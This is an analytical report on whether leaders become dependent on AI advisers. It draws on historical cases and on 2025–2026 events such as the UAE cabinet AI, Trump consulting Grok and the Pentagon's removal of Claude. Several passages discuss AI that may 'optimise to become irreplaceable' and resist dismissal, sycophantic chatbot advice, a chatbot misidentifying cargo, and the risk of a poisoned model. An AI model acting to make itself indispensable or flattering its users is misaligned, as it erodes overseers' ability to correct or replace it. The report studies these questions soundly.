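Tiberius, Rome's second emperor, shows that a ruler can recover from extreme dependence on an adviser. He faced no great emergency, but he had withdrawn from the capital with the encouragement of Sejanus, who commanded the imperial bodyguard. According to the historian Tacitus, Sejanus wanted to control who could visit the emperor and to handle most of his letters, which soldiers carried. From the year 27 Tiberius lived on the island of Capri, while Sejanus became the most feared man in Rome. Yuval Noah Harari has used their story to illustrate how an AI might gain control of a ruler.

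Yet Tiberius was able to remove Sejanus. According to the historian Josephus, the emperor's sister-in-law Antonia sent a trusted slave to Capri to warn him. In 31 Tiberius secretly appointed a new commander of the guard, Macro, and sent the Senate a long letter. Sejanus expected it to grant him new powers, but it denounced him, and he was dead by nightfall. Tiberius had needed a source of information that Sejanus did not control and a replacement whom the soldiers would obey. But he left the job itself unchanged, and six years later, if Tacitus is right, Macro had him smothered.

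The Hongwu emperor, who founded China's Ming dynasty, went further and abolished the chancellorship in 1380, after executing his chancellor for an alleged plot. He ordered his descendants never to restore the post. All the chancellor's paperwork then went to the emperor. By one often-cited count, he received 1,660 reports raising 3,391 matters in eight days of 1384, or more than 400 matters a day.

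Nobody could keep that up for long, and most of his successors did not try. Secretaries of modest rank began to read the reports and attach a slip with a suggested reply to each, which the emperor could approve or replace in red ink. Niu describes how these drafts became the decisions in practice. The practice developed over about fifty years and became routine in the 1430s, when a child was on the throne. Later emperors let palace eunuchs write many of the red-ink replies as well, so the secretaries had to win over the eunuchs to get their drafts approved. Both groups gained influence by doing work that remained after the emperor had abolished the office responsible for it.

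### What these cases cannot prove

Every ruler here faced more information than one person could handle or check, and every adviser helped decide what the ruler read. None of the advisers needed formal authority to make decisions. But these cases are well known largely because the advisers became powerful, or seemed to, so we cannot use them to estimate how often emergencies have this effect. If a hundred wartime rulers had each relied on a close adviser, we could have the same four stories whether four of those rulers had lost control or eighty had.

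Advisers who stayed weak left less for historians to study. Some powerful advisers may also be missing from the historical record because they worked in secret. Zhang Tingyu, one of the first grand councillors, does not mention the Grand Council in his autobiography until 1733, more than two years after the council was founded. The official statutes did not describe it until 1818.

Many of the surviving accounts also come from the advisers' rivals. The officials who wrote China's dynastic histories competed with eunuchs for influence, Tacitus was a senator writing about a man who had terrorised the Senate, and Snow admired Tizard, whom Lindemann had pushed aside. These writers had reason to blame an adviser for what the ruler had wanted anyway.

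Comparisons within a single case are more useful because fewer other things differ. Lindemann had less influence over the rocket decision, where Jones could contradict him, than Snow thought he had over bombing. The Grand Council had more power under inexperienced regents than under its founder. These comparisons fit the theory, but they are few, and other things changed as well. Rome and Ming China also show that advisers can gain influence without an emergency, simply because a ruler is overloaded with ordinary work or withdraws from it.

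### How an AI adviser differs

Tang eunuchs adopted sons and married into powerful families, which gave them reasons to hold on to power and people to pass it to. An AI adviser has no office, no heirs and no family to enrich. It also has no troops of its own, though a system that runs air defences is a partial exception. But a department may keep the same AI system through several changes of leader. In that respect the system is more like the Grand Council than like Lindemann, who left with Churchill.

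Many copies of one model can also work at the same time, so a prime minister's office, the health department and the parliamentary committee that scrutinises them could all use the same one. Churchill learned something from Jones because Jones had reached his own view; a second copy of Lindemann would probably have doubted the rocket too. But copies make an adviser easier to test. A government could put the same question to a model a thousand times, changing one fact each time, to see what alters the recommendation, which no one could have done with Whitty.

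The company that makes a model can alter it overnight, which neither Tiberius nor anyone else could have done to Sejanus. If the company finds that the model exaggerates the effects of bombing, it can correct every copy at once, whereas Tizard could only write letters. The same power lets the company change the advice a minister receives, perhaps in an update the minister never hears about.

AI can also draft far faster than human secretaries. The Hongwu emperor's 400 matters a day would have kept a whole staff busy, but a language model could draft replies to all of them in minutes. Drafting by secretaries took half a century to become routine at the Ming court, partly because each emperor had to find secretaries he trusted and get used to relying on them. Within days, a government that already has the software could be using it to draft every emergency order, before anyone has learned what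 mistakes it tends to make.

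## How much do heads of government already use AI for advice?

Several governments already have AI software, and at least one head of government says he consults it. Ulf Kristersson, the Swedish prime minister, told the newspaper Dagens industri in August 2025 that he often used ChatGPT and Le Chat, a chatbot from the French company Mistral. He used them for a second opinion, asking what others had done about a problem or whether his government should think the complete opposite. His spokesman said he did not enter security-sensitive information.

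The evidence of use is strong because the Swedish prime minister described his own habit on the record. But he did not name a decision that a chatbot had changed, and Sweden was not in an emergency. A second opinion can give a leader more control. Churchill used Lindemann's figures to question his air marshals, and a prime minister could use a chatbot's counterarguments to question civil servants. The risk is that the chatbot also selects which foreign examples the prime minister hears about. Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, said that Swedes had not voted for ChatGPT and warned that relying on AI for simple things could lead to overconfidence in it.

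Kristersson is still prime minister. He asked to be dismissed after the September 2026 election, and parliament approved him again on 30 November with 127 votes for and 158 against. A nominee fails only if at least 175 members vote no, according to Sveriges riksdag's *Ulf Kristersson (M) godkändes som statsminister* (2026). Kristersson presented his new ministers on 4 December (Regeringskansliet, *Sveriges nya regering*, 2026).

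### AI in the cabinet

In June 2025 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that a National Artificial Intelligence System would become an advisory member of the cabinet in January 2026. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid announces government reshuffle with focus on foreign trade* says that the system would analyse the cabinet's decisions in real time and give technical advice. It would also join the boards of all federal bodies and government companies, according to The National's *Sheikh Mohammed announces AI system to become advisory UAE Cabinet member*. The official statements described a plan and did not give the system a vote.

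In September 2026 the UAE cabinet approved the launch of a Cabinet AI Advisor. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government* describes 32 specialised AI advisers that examine the programmes, policies and laws put before ministers. They assess each proposal's financial, economic, social and environmental impact, compare it with practice abroad and with national priorities, and make recommendations. They also work with ministries around the clock to follow up on cabinet decisions.

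Ministers still make the decisions, but the advisers' work resembles that of the Qing Grand Council, which had the most influence under rulers who could not check it. The advisers draw on "an approved set of inputs and sources", so whoever approves that set has some control over what ministers learn. The 32 advisers could check one another, like the experts in Weber's councils, only if they run on different models or read different documents.

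The same meeting approved another AI-supported system for issuing cabinet decisions, intended to keep government work going and speed up decision-making. It might only help prepare documents, or it might settle details that ministers never read. Neither the 2025 nor the 2026 announcement gives an example of a recommendation that ministers accepted or rejected, so there is good official evidence that the UAE has adopted these systems but none that they have influenced ministers' decisions.

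Albania's Diella began in early 2025 as an AI assistant on the government's website for public services. That September, the prime minister, Edi Rama, presented it as a minister that would keep corruption out of public procurement. But the president's decree made Rama responsible for creating and running the virtual minister, so formal authority stayed with him.

In December 2025 a court put the head of the state agency that built Diella under house arrest during an investigation into rigged tenders. *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption* (Sula, 2026) alleges that Diella was a cover for a scheme to embezzle public money. Diella still had the title of virtual minister in November 2026, when it presented a new model of centralised procurement in a video message, according to 24 ore's *Më pak burokraci*. The video is evidence that the government uses Diella to announce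 policy, but not that the software designed the reform or chose the winner of any contract. Diella may well have almost no control despite its title, the opposite of an adviser who makes decisions without holding office.

### Trump, Grok and Venezuela

The case closest to a real crisis decision rests on weaker evidence. Cortellessa's *What Trump Has Built* (2026), a profile in TIME magazine, describes a December 2025 meeting between President Trump and Elon Musk, whose AI company makes the chatbot Grok. Trump spent hours in the Oval Office asking Grok about his presidency and legacy. At the time he was ordering missile strikes on Venezuelan boats that he said were smuggling drugs, and he asked how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. Grok reportedly answered that Maduro was a repressive and deeply unpopular dictator and that many Venezuelans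 would probably celebrate.

American forces seized Maduro the following month. People celebrated, and Trump came away thinking that Grok was ingenious.

The account of the conversation comes from one unnamed official who was in the room, and no transcript is public. Even if it is accurate, Grok made a prediction about public opinion. It did not, on this account, recommend a raid. There are also two reasons to doubt that the prediction made much difference:

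- General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said after the raid that the force had been ready by early December, following months of planning. Trump was therefore asking about an operation that the military had already prepared.
- Grok's answer was unremarkable. The Venezuelan opposition had published tally sheets showing that Maduro lost the 2024 election heavily, so an ordinary intelligence briefing could have told Trump much the same thing.

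*Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026), an AFP report in The Korea Times, states that no evidence has emerged that the chatbot determined the operation. (The Wall Street Journal reported that the military used Anthropic's model Claude in the raid itself, which is separate from advising the president.) Grok's answer could still have made Trump more confident about something he was inclined to do, particularly if Grok is sycophantic.

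The effect on later decisions might be larger. If Trump trusts Grok more because Venezuelans celebrated, he is judging it on an easy question. Predicting that people will be glad to see an unpopular ruler go is much easier than predicting who will govern afterwards, and getting the first right is little evidence of being able to do the second.

### The request for the records

Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, the senior Democrats on the House Judiciary and Oversight committees, wrote to Trump about the meeting on 28 October 2026. They said that official exchanges with chatbots, including both the questions and the answers, are presidential records, which belong to the United States and which the White House must preserve by law (House Judiciary Democrats, 2026). This also applies to Trump's staff and advisers. The letter names ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity alongside Grok.

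Raskin and Garcia objected that Trump had consulted a chatbot but not Congress about using force in Venezuela. They also argued that a chatbot's owner can shape its advice. In July 2025, Grok praised Hitler after Musk had it changed to stop it giving "politically correct" answers. Musk also has large business interests in China, an ally of Maduro's government. None of this shows that anyone altered what Grok told Trump about Venezuela, but a president using a private company's chatbot would have no easy way to tell if someone had altered its answers.

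The letter's best example of AI affecting a decision involves the US military rather than the president. It cites a CNN report, based on unnamed sources, that the military was preparing to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of an intelligence assessment that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Before the interception, officials discovered that the assessment's author had relied on a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. If CNN's account is right, the chatbot's mistake pushed the military towards a confrontation with China. A leader could similarly act on AI advice without using a chatbot or knowing that a subordinate had.

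Raskin and Garcia asked for a briefing by 11 November. An unnamed White House official told Politico that the administration preserves all records the law requires, which neither confirms nor denies the meeting. As members of the minority party, the two could not compel an answer. But they would be in line to chair the committees if Democrats won the House in November's elections, according to *House Democrats Demand Trump Preserve Grok AI Chats After TIME Report* (Cortellessa, 2026).

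In March 2025, the magazine New Scientist used Britain's freedom of information law to obtain the ChatGPT history of Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary. He had asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on. Chat records like these are better evidence of what a politician asked than an anonymous account or a leader's own description, but they don't show what Kyle did with the answers.

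### The tariff formula

None of the leaders mentioned so far is known to have used AI while exercising a declared emergency power. Some people think the Trump administration did when it set tariffs on most of the world in April 2025.

On 2 April Trump declared that America's trade deficits were a national emergency. Using the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, he announced a tariff of at least 10 per cent on goods from nearly every country and higher rates for dozens of them. The journalist James Surowiecki soon noticed that the higher rates followed a simple pattern. The White House replied that officials had calculated the effect of other countries' trade barriers, and the Office of the US Trade Representative published this formula:

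Δτ = (x − m) / (ε × φ × m)

Here x is US exports to a country and m is US imports from it. The number ε measures how strongly imports respond to their price, and φ is the share of a tariff that passes through into import prices. A tariff of Δτ therefore changes prices by φ × Δτ and imports by ε × φ × Δτ × m. The formula comes from setting this change in imports equal to x − m, the change needed to close the trade gap. The Trade Representative's office said that measuring thousands of foreign taxes and regulations individually would be difficult or impossible, so it instead used the tariff that would eliminate the deficit.

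The office set ε at −4 and φ at 0.25. Their product is −1, so the formula reduces to (m − x)/m, the deficit divided by imports. The administration then halved the result and applied the 10 per cent minimum. Indonesia, for example, sold the United States about $28 billion of goods in 2024 and ran a surplus of about $18 billion. Dividing the second figure by the first gives 64 per cent, and half of that is 32 per cent, which was Indonesia's new tariff.

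Within hours, people noticed that chatbots gave similar answers. The Verge, a technology news site, asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok for an easy way to calculate tariffs that would bring each bilateral deficit to zero. All four suggested some version of dividing the deficit by imports, and some suggested halving the result. The list of tariffs also included the uninhabited Heard and McDonald Islands, which critics took as a sign that nobody had read the list through.

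The resemblance is weak evidence. Anyone who asks for an easy tariff based on the deficit has already specified most of the answer, and dividing the deficit by imports is about the simplest calculation. A chatbot that could search the web may also have found news of the real tariffs. The method also has a plausible human source, since it resembled one that Trump's trade adviser Peter Navarro had published during Trump's first term. The Washington Post reported, citing unnamed people, that staff had prepared several options and that Trump chose this one less than three hours before the announcement. Chatbots learn from published text, so they and the officials may have drawn on the same ideas.

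When CBS asked whether AI had generated the list, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said no. He said the list included the islands so that exporters could not avoid tariffs by shipping goods through places left off it. Nobody with knowledge of the process has publicly said that AI was involved. An aide could have asked a chatbot without telling Lutnick, but there is no direct evidence that one did.

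The formula better illustrates the verification gap. Brent Neiman, an economist whose research the Trade Representative's office had cited, wrote that φ should have been about 0.95, which would make the calculated rates roughly a quarter as high. Indonesia's 32 per cent would fall to about 8, which the minimum would raise to 10. Most other American tariff laws require an agency to investigate before the president acts, which gives outsiders a chance to find a mistake like this. The emergency law did not, so economists examined φ only after Trump had announced the rates, and a chatbot's error could also have gone unchecked until then.

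The tariffs also show that a leader can quickly drop advice that works badly. The higher rates took effect on 9 April, and Trump suspended most of them that day after bond markets fell. Courts took much longer. The Court of International Trade ruled against the tariffs in May 2025, a federal appeals court agreed by seven votes to four in August, and the Supreme Court did so by six to three in *Learning Resources* in February 2026. These rulings were about the president's powers, so the courts did not need to establish who or what had produced the formula.

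### Proven use and proven influence

The evidence that leaders use AI for advice is weakest for decisions involving emergency powers, where it would matter most. Kristersson and the UAE cabinet openly use AI or plan to, but in ordinary government. The tariffs were a clear use of emergency powers, but there is no direct evidence that AI helped to set them. Trump's questions about Maduro fall in between, since he was considering military action but did not need a declared emergency to order it.

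Openly acknowledged use of AI in crisis decisions appears to be rare, although nobody has a reliable count. The amount of research on AI and crises is a poor guide to how often governments use it. In *AI for a Planet Under Pressure*, Galaz, Schewenius and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 8,500 academic publications and included a chapter on preparing for interconnected shocks, but they studied AI as a research method and chose not to focus on how governments apply it.

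Public statements could overstate or understate how much leaders use AI. The UAE and Albania want to look modern, so they have a reason to exaggerate what their systems do. A leader who has just ordered a raid or closed a border has a reason to keep quiet about consulting a chatbot, because critics would blame any mistake on it. Kristersson faced ridicule just for asking for second opinions. The lack of admissions is therefore only modest evidence that leaders do not use AI in a crisis.

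To show that an AI influenced a leader's decision, and not only that the leader used it, an investigator would need to know what the leader intended before consulting it, what it answered, and what the leader then did differently. For the Maduro raid, a dated log of the conversation would show what Grok answered, and military records might show whether Trump had already made up his mind. Even a complete transcript would probably not settle whether Grok influenced him unless he changed the plan afterwards or had been undecided until it replied.

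## Can a leader dismiss an AI system on which an emergency operation depends?

A leader who cannot tell how much an AI system has influenced a decision can still regain control by getting rid of the system. Tiberius removed Sejanus once he had a replacement whom the soldiers would obey. But a leader who needs the system to fight a war or stop a bank run may have the right to dismiss it but be unable to do so in time. The best test so far came in 2026, when the US Department of Defense removed an AI model that it was using in a war.

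### The Pentagon's break with Anthropic

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, announced a $200 million defence contract in July 2025. Claude became the first AI model on the Pentagon's classified networks and was the only one until early 2026. Staff could use ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok only for unclassified work. Many used Claude through the Maven Smart System, the data company Palantir's platform for analysing intelligence and choosing targets.

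The military used Claude in the January 2026 raid that captured Nicolás Maduro. According to a senior official quoted in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), an Anthropic executive then asked Palantir about Claude's part in the raid in a way that implied disapproval. Anthropic denied this and said its talks with partners had been routine and technical.

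The question alarmed Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) reports a podcast interview in which he recalled thinking, "what if this software went down, some guardrail picked up, some refusal happened" in the next such operation. He took the problem to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth. Michael described a "whoa moment" when the department's leaders realised that they depended on one software provider and had no alternative.

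Anthropic and the Pentagon were already arguing about their contract because Anthropic would not allow the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes. On 24 February Hegseth gave the company until that Friday to agree. Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026) reports that he threatened either to declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk and cut ties, or to use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing private industry in the national interest, to make the company adapt its model. Only the second threat would have kept Claude available, so the Pentagon had apparently not decided whether it could manage without it.

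Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. Most had to stop at once, but he gave the Pentagon six months. He also threatened the company with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help with the phase-out, according to *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic technology* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026).

The United States and Israel attacked Iran within hours of the president's order to phase out Claude. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command used Claude in the strikes to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles. The order permitted this because it allowed six more months of use. But the president had allowed that time because the military had already built Claude into its systems.

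On 17 March the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month just to start moving operations in Iran to other products, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). In June the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI on classified systems, Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported. By 10 September, Michael told reporters, about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved and the rest would follow by the end of the month.

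On 5 October the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products. The Pentagon had missed its end-of-August target because so many systems contained Claude, according to *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean article on the BBC's report.

A leader who doesn't know where an AI system is running can't be sure of having dismissed it, and accounts conflict over when Claude was removed from Maven, the military's main targeting platform. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), Michael says that all the Maven work had moved "months ago". The BBC's sources said that Claude was still in Maven in late September. Both could be partly right if Palantir had moved most users to other models but left Claude in some automated tasks. Michael was responsible for the change, so he also had a reason to make it sound quick. If the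 BBC's sources were right, he was mistaken, or misleading, about which model was sorting intelligence in Maven.

### A model, a supplier or AI itself

Michael's "whoa moment" was about whether Claude was indispensable. An operation can depend on a particular model, on the company that supplies it, or on having AI at all.

Dependence on a model comes largely from the work that people build around it. *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), a Reuters report in Air Force Times, describes how developers had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write many of Maven's prompts and workflows, so Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software. Staff also stood to lose the agents they had made to search through data. One contractor in the report called Claude the best model and complained that Grok answered the same query inconsistently. Six months later, Michael said that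 Maven's users much preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok far faster than either. He was defending his own policy, but the models had also changed by then.

A customer can depend on a supplier through contracts, security approvals and people. Michael said that Anthropic had become "deeply embedded" while its rivals had done less to send engineers to work alongside customers. Any replacement also needed certification for classified networks. Joe Saunders, who runs a government contractor, told Reuters that certifying an existing system could take 12 to 18 months.

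The Pentagon finished replacing Claude in a little over seven months. Neither Claude nor Anthropic was indispensable over that period, and people who work with a system may overestimate how long it takes to replace. But on the night of the first strikes, no other model was ready to take over. A leader in an emergency may have only days, so a government that can replace a system over several months may still be unable to do so during an operation.

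It is also less clear that the Pentagon could replace Palantir. Toh and Mullins (2026) point out in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* that taxpayers funded Maven's development but Palantir owns the platform and licenses it to the military. Google was the main contractor until 2018, when it withdrew after employee protests and Palantir took over. The project was about a year old then, and nobody has tried to remove Palantir now that commanders use Maven in many of their targeting operations.

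Toh and Mullins also doubt that the Pentagon has adequately replaced Claude. However, the reports they cite on the Pentagon's difficulties date from March, so they provide little evidence of how well the new models worked in October.

It is harder to tell whether the military depends on AI in general, because the Pentagon gave Claude's work to other AI systems and never tried to do without AI. That choice would make sense if AI were indispensable, but also if it were merely useful and several companies were eager to sell it.

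Some staff went back to older methods. One official told Reuters that people were searching large datasets by hand in programs such as Microsoft Excel. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes of work with Claude at home would take four hours on government systems. That official could not build agents on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI platform, or connect it to an email inbox. A department where many people still work this way can do a good deal without advanced AI, though slowly.

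Slowness matters more in targeting, where a commander may need an answer before a missile launcher moves. No public evidence shows how many targets the military could have processed in Iran without AI, or how many more mistakes it would have made at the same speed.

### Who had leverage during the delay?

Nothing in the published accounts suggests that Claude resisted removal or changed its work to make itself harder to replace. It stayed in use because people found it useful and needed time to build substitutes. Weber remarked that being indispensable does not by itself bring power, and this fits Claude well.

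Anthropic had leverage before the order because it was the only company with a model on the classified networks. An official admitted to Axios in February that its rivals were "just behind" in specialised government work. But Anthropic did not win the argument. The Pentagon signed agreements with other companies, and a federal appeals court upheld its blacklisting of Anthropic in September, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Cutting off the service during the war would have exposed the company to the penalties Trump had threatened. Michael also worried that a rogue developer could "poison the model" so that it misled the military, though he gave no example of anyone doing so.

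The people who used and maintained the systems had the most influence over the pace of replacement. A Pentagon technologist told Reuters that some staff were "slow-rolling" it because they were still using Claude to create automated workflows. Those workflows would have given the department more to replace. The chief information officer of another federal agency planned to delay, betting that the government and Anthropic would settle. Frederick the Great's officials had used similar methods against his decrees on serfdom.

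Unlike Frederick's officials, the staff could only delay the order. One official said they were complying because "no one wants to end their career over this". Still, an AI system can remain in use for a while despite such an order if its users prefer it and control how quickly the order is carried out, even if the system has no aims of its own and no means of resisting.

### When the authorities cannot act without AI

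The Pentagon could dismiss Claude partly because other AI systems could do the work. The economists Jon Danielsson of the London School of Economics and Andreas Uthemann of the Bank of Canada consider a deeper dependence, in which central banks and financial regulators cannot manage a crisis without AI.

*On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2023) describes how a regulator comes to depend on AI. The regulator first uses it for tasks such as checking compliance, where data is plentiful and mistakes do little harm. The system does well at low cost, so managers trust it with harder work. They may insist that it only gives advice. But suppose it scans the financial system for weaknesses, simulates the possible responses, and presents ministers with two options, one of them sensible and the other disastrous. The ministers have little choice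 but to take the advice, and they cannot easily find out whether there was a third option.

The authorities may eventually be unable to switch off an AI system, or to exercise control without it, because it performs vital functions. Exchanges can stop a sudden crash today by halting trading, but Danielsson and Uthemann think this would be much harder once AI systems were working across many markets and institutions. They write that in a sense AI "optimises to become irreplaceable", but their argument holds even if the system isn't trying to make itself irreplaceable. Managers would create the same dependence if they kept giving it more work because it was cheap and reliable.

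In the worst financial crises, political leaders take charge because only they have the legitimacy to bypass laws or move very large sums between groups of people. The Swiss government, for example, used emergency law to arrange the rescue of Credit Suisse in 2023. A finance minister who takes charge in such a crisis also takes over whatever systems the central bank has come to rely on. But severe crises also bring regulators, bankers, judges and ministers, who know different things, into the same discussions. Danielsson and Uthemann consider this process robust, and it might reveal an option that the AI had left out.

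AI may also be least reliable when leaders need it most, a problem called wrong-way risk. A typical rich country has a systemic financial crisis in only one year out of 43, and each crisis differs from the last, so there is little data to learn from. But human experts have seen just as few crises, so an AI system that is less reliable in a crisis than in routine work may still be better than a minister's staff, and the minister could be right to follow it.

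In later work, Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, use a mathematical model to ask how AI in private firms would change the crisis itself. Each investor decides whether to stay in a market or run. Staying costs c and brings in b if there is no crisis, while running pays nothing. A crisis happens if enough money leaves to exceed the system's resilience, θ. A fraction μ of investors use AI and always get out if they try. The others are slower and succeed with probability p. A crisis then occurs whenever θ is below this threshold:

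θ* = (c/b) × [(1 − μ)p + μ]

The part in square brackets is the share of investors who would get out if everyone tried. As an invented example, suppose c is half of b and people get out 60 per cent of the time. The threshold is 0.30 if no investors use AI, 0.40 if half do, and 0.50 if all do. A financial system with a resilience of 0.35 would survive in the first case and fail in the other two, although the banks themselves had not changed.

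The result follows from an assumption that AI gets investors out faster, not from measurements of real markets. Danielsson and Uthemann expect that crises which once took days or weeks will take minutes or hours. Because a committee of officials could not meet in that time, Danielsson and Uthemann recommend that authorities develop their own AI, connect it directly to private firms' systems, and set up emergency lending that starts automatically when prices fall by a given amount.

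Some of this advice would deepen the dependence they warned about. A central bank that uses AI to keep up with private AI has more to lose by switching its own AI off. The automatic lending is different because officials choose the trigger in advance and can publish it. Officials hand over the decision openly, as they would with a law requiring a flood barrier to close automatically, though they give up some discretion during the crisis.

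So far this is mainly a forecast. The 2023 paper relied on anecdotal evidence that the authorities used AI mostly for routine forecasting, basic analysis and simple data processing. A 2025 article by the same economists for the Systemic Risk Centre says that authorities are struggling to keep up with private firms, which is closer to the opposite problem. It recommends engaging AI companies in the authority's own country, because the authority could not exercise the necessary control over a foreign system.

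Danielsson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, expects most public and private institutions to end up running the same few models. The only exception he names among the authorities is the Bank of Korea, which has its own platform and a domestic model. The Pentagon could threaten Anthropic with American law and choose among American competitors, but a central bank outside the United States might have neither option in a dispute with its supplier.

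### Does the reliance outlast the crisis?

The harm from being unable to dismiss an AI system during an emergency is limited if the government can drop it afterwards. The economic historian Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that governments rarely give back everything they gain in a crisis. In his account, which compares the process to a ratchet, American government expanded sharply in the world wars and the Depression, then shrank, but stayed larger than it would have been without the crisis.

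Higgs cared more about the government's powers than its budget. An emergency creates agencies, legal precedents and groups that benefit from them, and it changes what people regard as normal. After people have lived with a new power for several years, they object to it less, and officials can revive it more easily in the next crisis.

Critics doubt that crises explain so much of government's growth. Government grew in most rich countries during the twentieth century, so part of what looks like a ratchet may be a trend that would have continued anyway. In 1993 the economist Randall Holcombe raised this doubt about American federal spending. Many wartime measures also disappeared. The United States ended most rationing soon after the Second World War, and federal spending fell from about 40 per cent of national income in 1945 to little more than 10 per cent three years later. The ratchet theory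 is compatible with a large fall as long as some of the increase remains, which makes it hard to refute.

Maven's history presents the same difficulty. The Pentagon began the project in 2017 to analyse battlefield intelligence, and the military has since used it in one conflict after another, in Iraq, Syria and Iran. The Pentagon's AI chief said that by September 2026 Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" systems for analysing data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*).

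But the wars may not have caused Maven's spread. The Pentagon also has an "AI first" policy that covers recruitment and supply chains, and it would probably have combined some of its older data systems in peacetime. Evidence of a ratchet would be tasks that commanders gave to Maven because of a war and did not take back when the fighting eased. The published accounts do not separate those tasks from the rest.

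The consolidation makes Maven harder for the military to stop using. In Maven's first years, a commander who lost access to it could return to the older systems. Once the military has stopped maintaining those systems and training people on them, it would have to rebuild them before commanders could use them again.

### Forgetting how to work without it

People also lose skills they stop using. The best evidence comes from medicine and aviation, where researchers can measure performance with and without automation.

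In a 2025 paper in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Budzyń and colleagues studied colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish clinics, before and after the clinics started using AI to help doctors find growths. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of these examinations in the three months before the clinics introduced AI and in 22.4 per cent in the three months after. The study did not assign patients at random, so differences between the patients may explain some of the fall, but the doctors were experienced and the change came quickly.

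The skills most useful for checking a machine may fade first. In 2014 Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with some of the automation turned off. The pilots could still mostly control the aircraft by hand, but they had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising when an instrument had failed. An intelligence analyst might similarly remember how to search a database but no longer notice that a report is out of date. According to press reports, an error of this kind contributed to the strike on a school in Minab during the Iran war.

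An organisation can lose skills even if none of its staff forget anything. In *AI and financial stability*, Danielsson (2025) warns that automation can remove junior jobs in risk management and operations, which would leave fewer people able to oversee the systems later. He offers no measurements, but this is plausible because senior officials usually learn to spot bad analysis by doing analysis themselves.

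Lost skills can be recovered if someone notices in time. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching officers to navigate by the stars as satellite positioning took over, then resumed in 2015 out of concern that an enemy could disrupt the satellites. Resuming was easier because it was peacetime and the method had not changed. The staff who returned to Excel in March 2026 also had an advantage, because Anthropic's contract was only eight months old and many of them had recently done the same work by hand, which their successors may never have done.

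## Do people rely more on AI advice under crisis pressure?

The doctors and pilots who lost skills to automation lost them during routine work. An emergency could make people more dependent, because someone with no time to check a machine's recommendation has little choice but to accept it. It could also make them less dependent, if frightened people ignore a new tool and go back to the methods and colleagues they know.

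### What crises do to human decisions

In 1963 the political scientist Charles Hermann described a crisis as a surprise that threatens an organisation's most important goals and leaves little time to respond. He proposed that authority contracts in a crisis, with decisions moving up the hierarchy or involving fewer people, and that the organisation uses fewer channels of communication, although the remaining ones may carry more than anyone can absorb. One of his examples was General Joffre, who stuck to his planned offensive in August 1914 and neglected French commanders who tried to warn him of a German envelopment. Hermann's paper, which Boin (2008) reprinted in *Crisis Management*, illustrates these ideas with case studies and small experiments but does not measure how often they hold.

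Staw, Sandelands and Dutton argued in 1981 that individuals, groups and organisations all respond to threats by taking in less information and tightening control. They called this threat rigidity, because people fall back on familiar responses even when the situation is new. The theory became popular, but researchers have done little to develop it. DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues (2025), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, reviewed four decades of work and concluded that researchers still need to establish which threats cause rigidity and under what conditions.

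Neither theory covers AI, and the two could support opposite predictions. If a prime minister consults fewer people in a crisis and an AI system is one of the few sources left, the system's influence grows. But if staff have barely used the system before the crisis, threat rigidity predicts that they will drop it. How governments use AI in calm periods may therefore matter more than anything that happens during the emergency.

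Centralisation is also less universal than Hermann's paper suggests. 't Hart, Rosenthal and Kouzmin (1993) accept that it is the most widely reported way bureaucracies adapt to crises, but describe seven others. After the explosion on Apollo 13, for example, mission control gradually gave the astronauts some of its control. Dutch police commanders facing riots in the early 1980s called in reinforcements directly and got formal permission afterwards. The main causes in such cases were time pressure on the people at the scene and overload at the centre.

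Overload can also pass power to an adviser. During the 1973 Yom Kippur War, President Nixon was preoccupied with Watergate and left much of the crisis to Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser. Nixon quickly accepted Kissinger's suggestion of a nuclear alert to deter the Soviet Union. Aghion and Tirole's model would predict this, but in many of the other cases power moved to junior people in the field. If a duty officer uses AI, the system's influence in a crisis will depend on how that officer treats its advice, which the president may never see.

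Stress might make leaders more willing to listen. Driskell and Salas tested the idea that stress centralises decision-making in a laboratory study of small groups. They found that under stress, both high-status and low-status members became more receptive to what others told them. A laboratory group is very different from a cabinet, but the result is a reason not to assume that leaders under pressure stop taking advice.

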